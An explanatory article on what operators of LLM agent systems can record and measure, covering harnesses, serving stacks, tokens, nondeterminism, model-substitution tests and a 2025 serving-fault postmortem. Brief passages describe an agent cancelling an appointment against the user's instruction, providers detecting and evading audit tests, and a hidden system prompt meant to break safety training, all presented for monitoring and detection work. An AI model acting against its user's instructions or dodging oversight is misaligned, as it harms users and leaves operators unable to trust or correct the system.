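# What an operator can observe and measure in an LLM-based agent system

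## What are the layers of an agent system, and who can see them?

An agent system is a large language model together with the software that lets it act. The model only takes in text and produces text. The software supplies that input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment, and feeds the results back to the model, repeating this until the task ends. Companies use agent systems to write code, answer customers and process claims. The person or organisation that deploys and runs an agent system is its operator. Operators need to know what the agent did, what text it had received at that point, and whether the system has changed since it passed last month's tests.

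A system is observable to the extent that engineers can work out its internal state from the data it emits. For a conventional web service, these data are usually response times, error rates and processor load. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) argues that language models need more than these measurements, because a model can return fluent, well-formed text that is false. Response times don't distinguish false answers from true ones. Better evidence is spread across several parts of the system, some of which may belong to another company.

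### A refund, step by step

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agents, uses the example of a customer refund that passes through several agents. A version with one agent is enough to show the parts. A customer writes to an online shop that the coffee machine in order 4417 arrived with a cracked tank and that she wants her 129 dollars back. The shop's agent has three tools: `get_order` fetches an order record, `check_policy` applies the shop's refund rules, and `issue_refund` pays the refund.

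The message first reaches the harness, the program around the model that assembles its input, executes its tool calls and repeats the loop. The harness puts together the context, which is everything the model receives for one call. In this case that means:

- the system prompt, where the shop has written the agent's role, meaning its function, limits and manner (handle refunds, check the policy before paying, pass anything above 200 dollars to a human);
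- definitions of the three tools;
- a note from memory, the text that the harness stores between conversations, recording that this customer had a refund in March;
- the customer's new message.

A tool definition contains a name, a description and a list of arguments, but not the tool's code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that its model, Claude, receives only this definition and, later, the result. If a bug in `issue_refund` refunds customers twice, nothing in the model's context will show it.

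The harness sends the context to the serving stack, the software between the request and the weights. A template there turns the separate messages into one sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Some tokens are control markers that show where the system prompt ends and the customer's message starts. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a library that runs open models, describes two models built on Mistral-7B that expect different markers and perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template may also add a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without that marker, some models continue the customer's complaint instead of answering it.

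The weights come next. These are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what the model computes. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes this stage in vLLM, an open-source serving program. vLLM passes the prompt tokens through the weights, and each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation (Gordic writes "hidden state"). The program uses the activation at the last position to calculate a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability. A sampler picks one token according to the operator's settings, which may include some randomness. The program then runs the new token through the weights to get the next one, and continues until it reaches an end marker, a length limit or another stopping condition.

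The model's output may begin with a reasoning trace, which is text it writes for itself before it answers or acts. In the coffee machine example, it might write that the tank was broken on arrival and that it should look up the order and check the policy. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a named function with arguments. In the raw output, this call is still only text. Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows a weather assistant's call, in which a pair of markers encloses the function's name and its arguments in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. A parser in the serving stack has to find this text and pass it to the harness as a call. A parser built for another model's format may miss it, in which case the harness receives odd-looking text and does nothing.

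The serving stack can also change the output earlier, during decoding. Gordic describes guided decoding, in which the program sets the score of every token that would break a given grammar to minus infinity. A server with this setting produces well-formed calls even when the model would not have without it.

The harness then runs `get_order`, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends everything to the model again. In the second round, the model calls `check_policy`. In the third, it calls `issue_refund` with order 4417 and 129 dollars, and in the fourth it writes a message telling the customer that her money is on its way. One refund has taken four calls to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each tool call adds to the context, and every model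 has a context window, which limits the total number of input and output tokens. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that the harness can send back to OpenAI's server but cannot read.

The harness keeps records throughout. In OpenTelemetry, a common logging standard, a span is one timed step, and a trace is the linked set of spans for one request. Wang and colleagues show why this linking is useful with log lines from their own refund example. Their policy agent approves a refund of 1,299 for a defective product and writes its justification in a field named "reason". The refund service requires "refund_reason_code", so it rejects the request with an error. The error appears under the tool agent's name, and only the trace's shared identifier links it to the policy agent, where it originated.

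### Three kinds of operator

What an operator can see depends mostly on who controls the machines that run each step. An API operator reaches the model only through the interface of a provider, the company that serves it. A self-hosting operator runs an open-weight model on machines it controls. A model developer trained the model and, here, also serves it and builds the agent. The table shows the raw access each operator has, assuming it controls its own harness.

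| Layer | API operator | Self-hosting operator | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | Complete files | Complete files |
| Serving stack | Settings the provider exposes | Complete | Complete |
| Tokens | Text; log-probabilities if the provider offers them | Every token and its scores | Every token and its scores |
| Activations | None | Whatever the serving software can save | Whatever the serving software can save |
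| Reasoning trace | As much as the provider returns | Full text | Full text |
| Context and memory | What the harness sent | The exact sequence the model received | The exact sequence the model received |
| Tool calls | Full for tools the harness runs; the provider's account for tools it runs | Full | Full |
| Role | The operator's own instructions | All instructions in the prompt | All instructions in the prompt |
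| Records | Harness logs | Harness and server logs | Harness and server logs |

When an operator uses a model through an API, its log of its own requests doesn't contain everything the model received. Bolin explains that OpenAI's API customer supplies instructions, tool definitions and messages, and that OpenAI's server arranges them into the final prompt. The server also writes the system message. The shop could therefore keep a complete log of its requests and still lack part of the text the model had received when it refunded the coffee machine.

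Access to reasoning traces varies more between operators. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that reasoning tokens are not visible through the API, although they take up room in the context window and OpenAI charges for them. In Bolin's example, the harness receives a short summary and an encrypted copy, which it sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss includes its raw reasoning in its output, where whoever runs the model can read it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models will not offer this for the time being. OpenAI does let API operators request the log-probabilities of the output text.

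The provider may also run some tools. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and one request from the shop could trigger several searches before a response comes back. The response lists what ran and what it returned, but the shop's harness didn't run these tools, so it has no record of its own to check the list against.

An operator who hosts the model can access most of what the table lists, with some work. The operator picks the template and the tool-call parser when starting the server, as the commands in vLLM's *Tool Calling* show. Activations take more effort. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* describes a feature that saves them to disk for chosen layers, along with the token IDs. For Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model whose activations have 4,096 numbers each, saving four layers for a text of about 8,000 tokens takes 268 megabytes. As Schmitt-Ulms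 presents it, the feature saves activations only for the prompt, so an operator who wants them for the agent's reply has to feed that reply back in as a prompt.

The last column follows from what a developer owns, and it holds only for agents that the developer runs itself. When a shop downloads open weights, the developer cannot see the shop's refunds. When the shop uses the model through the developer's interface, the developer's servers handle the requests but may not keep them. Bolin mentions customers under a "zero data retention" arrangement, for whom OpenAI stores a decryption key but none of the data. Neumann and Singh write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party typically sees only the components it manages. They add that open weights do not solve this, because the software around an open model can be closed. A shop that hosts its own model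 but buys its harness from a vendor may see less of the model's context than the table suggests.

### Recording, measuring and explaining

In the weakest sense people give the word, "observable" means that the data can be accessed. The shop has a recording if its log contains the call to `issue_refund`, with the order number and the amount. It has a measurement, which is a quantity with a known error, if it also knows that the agent issued the refund before checking the policy in 2 per cent of last month's refunds, and a hand count has shown how many such cases the automatic tally misses. It would have an explanation if it could say why the agent refunded this customer and, on the same basis, predict what the agent would have done if the tank had been intact or the note about March had been missing.

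An operator who stores an eight-billion-parameter model on its own disk has a file of about eight billion numbers. The operator can print any of them and compare two copies of the file exactly, but no one can say what almost all of them contribute to a decision about a coffee machine. The 268 megabytes of activations present a similar problem. They are an accurate recording, but someone still has to derive a quantity from them and then find out how often that quantity is wrong.

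Tool logs look easier to read, but they have the same gap. Wang and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent whose user asks it to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no slot. Every tool call can return a success code, so a monitor that looks for errors may not flag anything. But the log records the order of the calls, so once the operator writes down the rule that cancelling must come after confirming, it can use the log to measure how often the agent breaks that rule.

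The other case is harder to detect. An agent that handles expense claims classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it. The trace shows the agent successfully parsing the receipt, classifying the expense, checking the policy and submitting the payment. No rule about the order of steps would catch this error. A person or another model has to judge whether a sightseeing tour belongs at a conference, and that judge will sometimes be wrong too.

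Measuring an error rate requires cases where the answer is already known. Wang and colleagues created such cases by planting faults. They ran 32 tasks, from areas such as order processing and incident recovery, three times each, and altered one decision in 72 of the 96 runs, for instance by having the agent pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. A detector that examined the agent's messages, tool calls and results flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones. But the sample was small, so the absence of false alarms in 24 runs is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of nearly 12 per cent, and the repeated tasks widen the uncertainty further. A shop with a thousand honest refunds a day would want a tighter bound before letting such a detector interrupt payments. Faults that arise on their own may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

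In the same experiment, another module identified the exact step at which the fault entered, again in all 72 runs. This kind of explanation is useful for repairs but limited, because it locates the bad decision without explaining why a model would make it. Here the model had no such reason to find, because the experimenters had inserted the error themselves.

### Other ways to divide the system

An agent system can be divided into layers in different ways, because its machinery does not fix the boundaries. Neumann and Singh point out that what counts as a component depends on the observer's access, since an outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as one part, while the people who run it see a model, several filters, a review queue and layers of customisation. The Agent Stack's *Foundation Infrastructure, Models, and Inference*, a newsletter article, divides the lower half of an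 agent into infrastructure, the model as an asset, the serving system and an "interaction contract", which covers the rules of the provider's interface. The layered-mutability framework sorts the parts by how easily they change.

The division by request path has one practical merit. Most of its boundaries are points where one program hands data to another or one stage of computation feeds the next, so at each of them it makes sense to ask who could have kept a copy. Sisodia divides the system by type of monitoring instead, in a short survey built around five papers, one for each of five layers:

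- Model internals covers activations and other internal states. Sisodia's example is a set of small classifiers that read simple statements, such as a person's occupation, out of a model's activations.
- Confidence and calibration covers the certainty that a model states along with its answer, and whether that certainty matches how often it is right.
- Behavioural monitoring takes in reasoning traces, tool calls and outputs.
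- Operational intelligence turns measurements and logs into summaries for the staff who keep the service running.
- Infrastructure tracing times the work inside the graphics processors and the traffic between machines.

Sisodia's scheme has no layer for context or tokens. If the agent turned down a valid claim because the note about the March refund belonged to a different customer, an investigator working through Sisodia's list would find no heading under which to look for the note. The behavioural layer combines tool calls and reasoning traces, which an API operator encounters separately. Sisodia describes the access this layer needs as black-box, meaning that it can be studied from outside the model. This is true for tool calls that the harness runs, but access to reasoning traces depends on the provider, and a customer of OpenAI's reasoning models gets a summary at most. The confidence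 layer is a quantity one might measure and has no fixed place in the system. The method Sisodia lists under it changes how the model is trained, which an API operator ordinarily cannot do.

The request path leaves out the hardware. Fragmented memory on a graphics processor can occasionally make a server drop requests, and in the shop's records this looks like a refund that stalled for no apparent reason. Sisodia's bottom two layers exist for such cases. Sisodia also asks whether low confidence in an answer reflects a difficult question or a server so short of memory that it has discarded cached computation. According to Gordic's account of vLLM, the server would redo the lost work, so delay seems a more likely symptom than low confidence. In either case, the operator would need hardware records to identify the cause.

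A fault can also arise from several layers together, although dividing a system into layers encourages people to look for it in just one. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee tells it that he feels overwhelmed, and a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier mistakes the combination for a mental health crisis, a language model writes a suitable response to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on him. An inspector who examined the database, the classifier and the model separately might well find no fault in any of them.

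## Can an operator tell which model is running, and whether it has changed?

A shop that hosts its own model can check the weights with one command. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. The shop can hash its weight files when the refund agent passes its tests, then hash them again later and compare the results. If the developer publishes hashes for its release, the shop can also confirm that it downloaded the right files.

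A matching hash covers only the files on disk, and the model a server runs can differ from them in several ways. Many serving programs can quantise a model as they load it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, say 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. This changes the weights in the graphics processor's memory but not the file. The server may also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of the main file, or use the wrong model altogether. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models locally, whose server ignored the model name in a request when only one model was running.

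The shop should therefore hash the files the server process opened, and store the start-up command, chat template and tokeniser files with the hash. It should also pin the serving version, usually by running the software from a fixed image that contains every library. A new release can change the kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on the graphics processor, which also affect the output.

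### Same weights, different answers

Even with all of this fixed, the shop will in practice get varying answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the variation to rounding.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

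The order of the additions changes because a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the kernels split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A complaint about a coffee machine that arrives at noon with forty other requests may go through different additions from the same complaint at midnight. The server would produce identical results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no customer controls what the others send. Engineers often blame the processor's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time, but running tokens through a language model does not normally involve any operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one graphics processor, it got identical bits every time.

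To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then wrote kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels are slower. On a smaller model, they took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvement, to do a job that took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings.

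LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source serving program, that builds on this work. With such a mode on, an operator can store the answers to a few fixed prompts and run the same prompts again later. Any difference in the answers means that something in the model, the software or the hardware has changed. This test is very sensitive, so it also picks up harmless changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also alter the output. Reasoning models are the most affected, because a small rounding difference in an early token can make the rest of the reasoning trace diverge.

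Without a deterministic mode, one changed answer is no evidence that the model has changed, so the operator has to ask the same question many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Operators who use a model through an API almost never have a deterministic mode. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several providers of two open models, with the sampler set to take the most probable token, and ran the same prompts on their own copies of the models. None of the outputs matched exactly.

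### What a model name proves

API responses usually include the model's name, but the provider's server writes that field, so it records only the provider's claim. Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough* that nothing in the exchange proves that the named model produced the text. Even when everyone is honest, names and weights may not match one to one. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, several names may lead to the same weights, and a rolling name, such as one ending in "latest", may lead to different weights next month. A dated name at least commits the provider to one version, and the operator should log it with every response.

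Asking the model to identify itself is even less useful. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to four open models and their quantised versions, 500 times each. At most, the models named their family or developer. When asked about their size or quantisation, they were right less than 5 per cent of the time. A system prompt claiming that the model was Meta's LLaMA usually changed the answer.

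A provider may serve a smaller or quantised model instead of the advertised weights because it costs less to run, or redirect requests to a variant with spare capacity when load is heavy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detection as a statistical problem, as does most later work. It tests whether a set of answers from the API and a set from a trusted reference could have come from the same distribution. Bruckner reports that Gao and colleagues examined 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for Meta's Llama models and found 11 whose answers did not fit the weights Meta had released.

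### Counting answers

The simplest version of such a test uses one question. Suppose that a reference model, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, answers "7" in 60 per cent of trials, while the model behind the API answers "7" in 45 per cent. The number of queries the operator needs depends on two choices. The significance level is the rate of false alarms it accepts when nothing has changed, conventionally 5 per cent. The power is the chance that the test raises the alarm when the change is real, and 80 per cent is a common target. For a test of one proportion, the number of queries is

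n = [(1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) / (0.60 − 0.45)]² ≈ 85

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two choices. Since each query needs only a token or so of output, the test costs next to nothing.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows the 60 per cent exactly. This is realistic if the operator has a local copy of the model that it can query thousands of times. With a closed model, it can instead save a sample of answers on the day the agent passes its tests and compare later answers with those. The saved sample is also noisy, so the operator needs about 173 answers from that day and another 173 when it checks for a change.

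Smaller differences take many more queries to detect. If the provider sends only a third of requests to the substitute, the share of "7"s falls to 55 per cent instead of 45, and the operator needs about 760 queries, nine times as many as before. An operator that runs the test every day at the 5 per cent significance level should also expect around 18 false alarms a year.

### Comparing whole answers

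A substitute model might pick "7" as often as the original does, so Gao and colleagues' test uses longer text. The operator collects several completions of the same prompts from the API and from the reference, and scores the similarity of any two completions by counting the positions where they match. If one model wrote all of them, a completion from the API should resemble those from the reference as closely as it resembles others from the API. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far the completions depart from this pattern. The operator then shuffles the labels "API" and "reference" several hundred times, recalculating the statistic each time, to see how large it would be by chance.

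The test needs only text, and the reference can be another API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, with the official services. On one shadow API, the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed significantly from OpenAI's own on two sets of test questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove that a service is faithfully serving the model, because the test covers only the samples evaluated. An operator that buys directly from OpenAI has no separate official service to compare against, so it has to use its own earlier samples.

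Quantisation is difficult to detect this way. Cai and colleagues compared models with their 8-bit versions and found that, for the smaller models, the test detected the quantised copy less than 20 per cent of the time, even when every answer came from it. The test did better on a larger model, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, its detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same as its false-alarm rate. Classifiers they trained on 10,000 samples from each version were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

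Substituting an 8-bit model may be hard to detect because 8-bit models often behave almost exactly like the originals. In Cai and colleagues' benchmarks, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 per cent. The smaller Llama-3-8B, however, fell from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, so a substitution that is hard to see in ordinary text can still reduce accuracy on a particular task.

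The test can also flag trivial differences. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B as served by Hugging Face, it found a difference in all 500 trials. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test found a difference in 21 per cent of trials.

Zhu and colleagues propose another method, the rank-based uniformity test, which is less sensitive to such slips. It requires a local copy of the claimed model, so it works only for models with open weights. The operator sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API, once each, and has the local copy answer every prompt 100 times. The operator then uses the local copy to score every answer. For each token in the answer, the local copy lists the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the actual tokens'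 positions in those lists. For each prompt, the operator notes where the API answer's score ranks among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over 100 prompts the ranks spread out evenly. If the ranks bunch together, that is evidence that the models differ. The test requires 100 short answers from the API and 10,000 from the local copy.

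Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power by simulating providers that sent between 0% and 100% of their traffic to a substitute, then averaging the detection rate across these shares. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three small models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider had added a hidden system prompt designed to break the model's safety training. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate.

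On live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96 per cent of trials at the provider Nebius and 99 per cent at Novita. It also flagged the genuine model in 9 per cent of trials when the model ran on a different type of graphics processor from the reference. An operator that assumes a 5 per cent false-alarm rate might therefore see nearly twice that rate. A flag also doesn't identify the cause, because quantisation, an altered template and a different default setting could all produce one.

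A dishonest provider can also recognise when it is being tested. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that checks incoming prompts against known benchmarks, then sends any matches to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. The rank-based test offers some protection because its prompts look like ordinary traffic, though Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows the method.

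### Fingerprints from single words

Bruckner's method also uses one-word answers, but to many questions. Language models asked for something random favour certain answers strongly and consistently. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 in all 30 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner gave ten such tasks (including numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and a coin flip) in four languages to 165 models on OpenRouter. The 326,047 responses cost 34 dollars.

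The distance between two models is the average difference between their answer distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common). The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between answers from two different models. To verify which model an endpoint serves, the operator collects one fingerprint from a trusted source and another from the endpoint, and accepts that the models are the same if the distance is below a threshold. The operator doesn't need access to weights or log-probabilities.

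Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the method misses substituted models at the same rate as it raises false alarms. It was 7.3 per cent with all 40 combinations of task and language, 9.5 per cent with 16 of them (240 queries, costing a few cents at most) and 23.3 per cent with one. Rates like these are good enough for choosing which endpoints to examine more closely. If ten endpoints in a thousand were serving the wrong model, a test with a 7.3 per cent error rate would catch about nine of them and also wrongly flag about 72 of the others. The substituted models in these trials were other models from the census, so the figures do not measure how well the method detects a quantised copy of the right model.

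The same model's fingerprint can differ between providers. Fingerprints of one model at two providers were typically 0.23 apart, and ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure were 0.39 apart. Updated weights, declared quantisation or caching could explain these gaps, and Bruckner presents the gaps as statistical deviations and does not claim fraud.

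The method also matched Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, to an open-weight Qwen model. The distance between them was 0.141, about the usual distance between two samples from one model. Ancestry is harder to establish because further training can erase the evidence of it. For example, a model that Nvidia derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

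The fingerprint depends on the model answering without reasoning first. Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason, including OpenAI's o-series, and some endpoints that kept reasoning when instructed not to. These error rates don't apply to agents that run on such models. Fingerprints also change when providers update their models, so operators need to renew the reference fingerprint.

### Identification from tool calls

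*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies the model behind an agent from the mistakes the agent makes when calling tools and how it corrects them. The method requires access to tool arguments and error messages, which an operator with its own harness already logs.

Zhao and colleagues use awkward strings as probes, such as an order number with an invisible character in the middle. The tester tells the agent to copy the string exactly into a tool's argument. Models split the string into tokens differently, and some tend to produce broken JSON, which the parser rejects. The harness sends back the error and the model tries again. In one example, two versions of Llama 3 both start by inserting a raw line break. The 8-billion-parameter version then tends to cut the string short, which causes another error, while the 70-billion-parameter version more often escapes the line break correctly,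 which the parser accepts. Zhao and colleagues record how often each candidate model moves from one kind of error or repair to the next, and choose the candidate most likely to produce the observed sequence.

The test covered six models: GPT-4o and five open models instructed to claim to be GPT-4o. The method identified the right model 65.2 per cent of the time with one probe, 92.8 per cent with ten and 96.0 per cent with 50. From the first error alone, it could only guess between two sizes of the same model, because both use the same tokeniser. When it also used the repairs, it was right 93 per cent of the time for the Llama pair and 97 per cent for the Qwen pair.

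The method always chooses one of its six candidates, so it would misidentify any other model. Only 50 probes were available for testing, so every trial in the 50-probe condition used the same set, and the 96 per cent result may depend on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not transfer to other models. The method also requires a harness that checks arguments strictly, returns informative errors and allows retries. Software that removes invisible characters would weaken the signal, and guided decoding very likely would too, because it prevents much of the broken JSON.

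### Serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

Faults in the serving stack can make answers worse even when the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers its customers got in August and September 2025 entirely to infrastructure bugs, so a hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the bug worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. After one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups tended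 to go there too, so some customers were affected repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

The second bug, a faulty configuration from 25 August, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable token. An older workaround had hidden this bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The bug's appearance could depend on which operations had run just before, or on whether debugging tools were on.

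Customers began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its own evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic told customers on 12 September that it had found the root causes, in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page.

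The first bug would have been hard to detect with sampling tests. If the wrong servers answered "7" in 45 per cent of trials and the right ones in 60 per cent, and 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers, an operator would need about 1.3 million queries to detect the difference with the power used earlier. Even in the worst hour, it would take about 3,300. This calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being misrouted. With sticky routing, a whole batch of test queries could go to a right server while the shop's customers were on a wrong one.

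The second bug was easier to observe from outside, because an operator could have counted the English replies in its own logs that contained Thai characters. But the operator could not have determined from that count whether the fault lay in the weights, the sampler or the hardware, and it had no way to inspect them. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys changes.

An operator who runs the hardware can also trace a request through the lower layers of the system. Sisodia summarises TRUFFLD, a tracing system by Xu and colleagues that records events in the serving program, the software beneath it and the individual kernels, and aligns them on one clock. It then reconstructs a tree of calls for each request, including traffic between machines. It requires no changes to the serving program, and in tests on clusters running Qwen3-8B it detected abnormal steps almost perfectly.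 However, TRUFFLD is designed to find why a request is slow or fails, so a kernel that returned the wrong token on time, as in Anthropic's third bug, might look normal in its records.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation would give an operator who uses an API a check close to the one a self-hosting operator gets by hashing the weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated zone in the processor that protects its contents even from the people who run the machine. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads, and that software can hash the weights. The chip signs the hashes with a key from its manufacturer. The operator checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones. A provider could still serve a quantised model, but the operator could tell that it wasn't the original.

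Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a model by serving Llama-3-8B with and without it on an Nvidia H100, one of the graphics processors that support it. With 64 requests at a time, throughput fell by less than 3 per cent and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell by 15 per cent. The smaller drop is probably more relevant because providers usually serve many customers at once, but it comes from a small model on one chip. Anthropic spreads its models over tens of chips or more, from three manufacturers, and every chip that handles the weights would need the same protection.

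The other requirement is the published hashes. Anyone can calculate the hash of an open model's weights. For a closed model, the operator would have to trust the developer about which model a hash identifies, but could still see whether the hash had changed. The operator would also need to know what the serving software does, which is why Cai and colleagues call for open-source components.

Attestation would not have prevented Anthropic's bugs, since a signed hash of faulty software is still valid. If the hash had included each server's configuration, customers could have seen that some requests were reaching differently configured machines and reported which server type their bad answers came from.

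Attestation also moves the operator's trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and counts companies that subvert attestation among the possible adversaries. Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a state. An online shop is unlikely to face such an opponent. Its more immediate difficulty is that it can't check attestation until providers offer it, which Cai and colleagues identify as the main barrier.

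## What do token records measure?

A model receives and produces text as tokens. The provider charges by the token, and the context window limits how many fit into one call. An operator can record the tokens themselves, their number, and the probability the model assigned to each one, depending on the access it has.

### How text becomes tokens

A tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number, the token ID. Most language models use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large collection of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. After many thousands of repetitions, common words are single tokens and rare words remain in several pieces. The tokeniser applies the same joins in the same order to new text, so a given text always produces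 the same tokens.

An example in Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) uses the public tokeniser of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. The question "What's 2+2?" becomes seven tokens: "What", "'s", a space, "2", "+", "2" and "?". Their IDs are 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17 and 30. The answer "4." becomes two tokens, with IDs 19 and 13.

Qwen2.5's chat template turns the same two messages into 40 tokens. Nine are the text of the messages, and the template adds the other 31. It puts five around each message: a marker that opens the message (151644), the name of the role, a line break, a marker that closes the message (151645) and another line break. The remaining 21 tokens come first and form a system message describing the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The template inserts this message when the operator supplies no system prompt, so the model still runs with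 one.

The template changes tool results more. When a calculator returns "4", the template turns that one token into 18, including three that open the model's next reply. It wraps the number in tool-response tags and places it under the role "user". If the shop ran its refund agent on Qwen2.5, the harness log would list the order record as a tool message, but the model would receive it as a tagged user message.

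Some tokenisers also add start or end markers. Hugging Face warns in its template manual that the template should already contain every marker the model needs, and that a second copy can hurt performance. The extra marker appears only in the token IDs, so an operator won't find it in formatted text saved before tokenising.

### One text, several token sequences

A tokeniser turns a text into one token sequence, but several sequences can decode to the same text. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces "Hel" and then "lo". The log stores "Hello", and tokenising that text again gives a single token. A five-letter word can be split in four places, so 2⁴ = 16 sequences can spell it if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. The tokeniser always returns the same one, but the model picks each token by probability and may produce a different sequence.

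vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from October 2025, gives this mismatch its name. In its example, the model produces "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the tokeniser later splits it into "HAV" and "ING". Both versions have two tokens, so an operator who compared only the counts would miss the difference.

Tool calls also drift because the system parses their text and then rebuilds it. Suppose the refund agent writes its call to `get_order` in compact JSON, with no space after the colons. The parser turns the text into a structured object. On the next round, the template converts the object back into text and, as LMSYS describes, puts a space after every comma and colon. The call means the same, but the model receives different tokens from the ones it generated. vLLM adds that some parsers also correct invalid JSON. The log then shows a valid call where the model produced a broken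 one, and an operator who relies on that log will undercount malformed calls.

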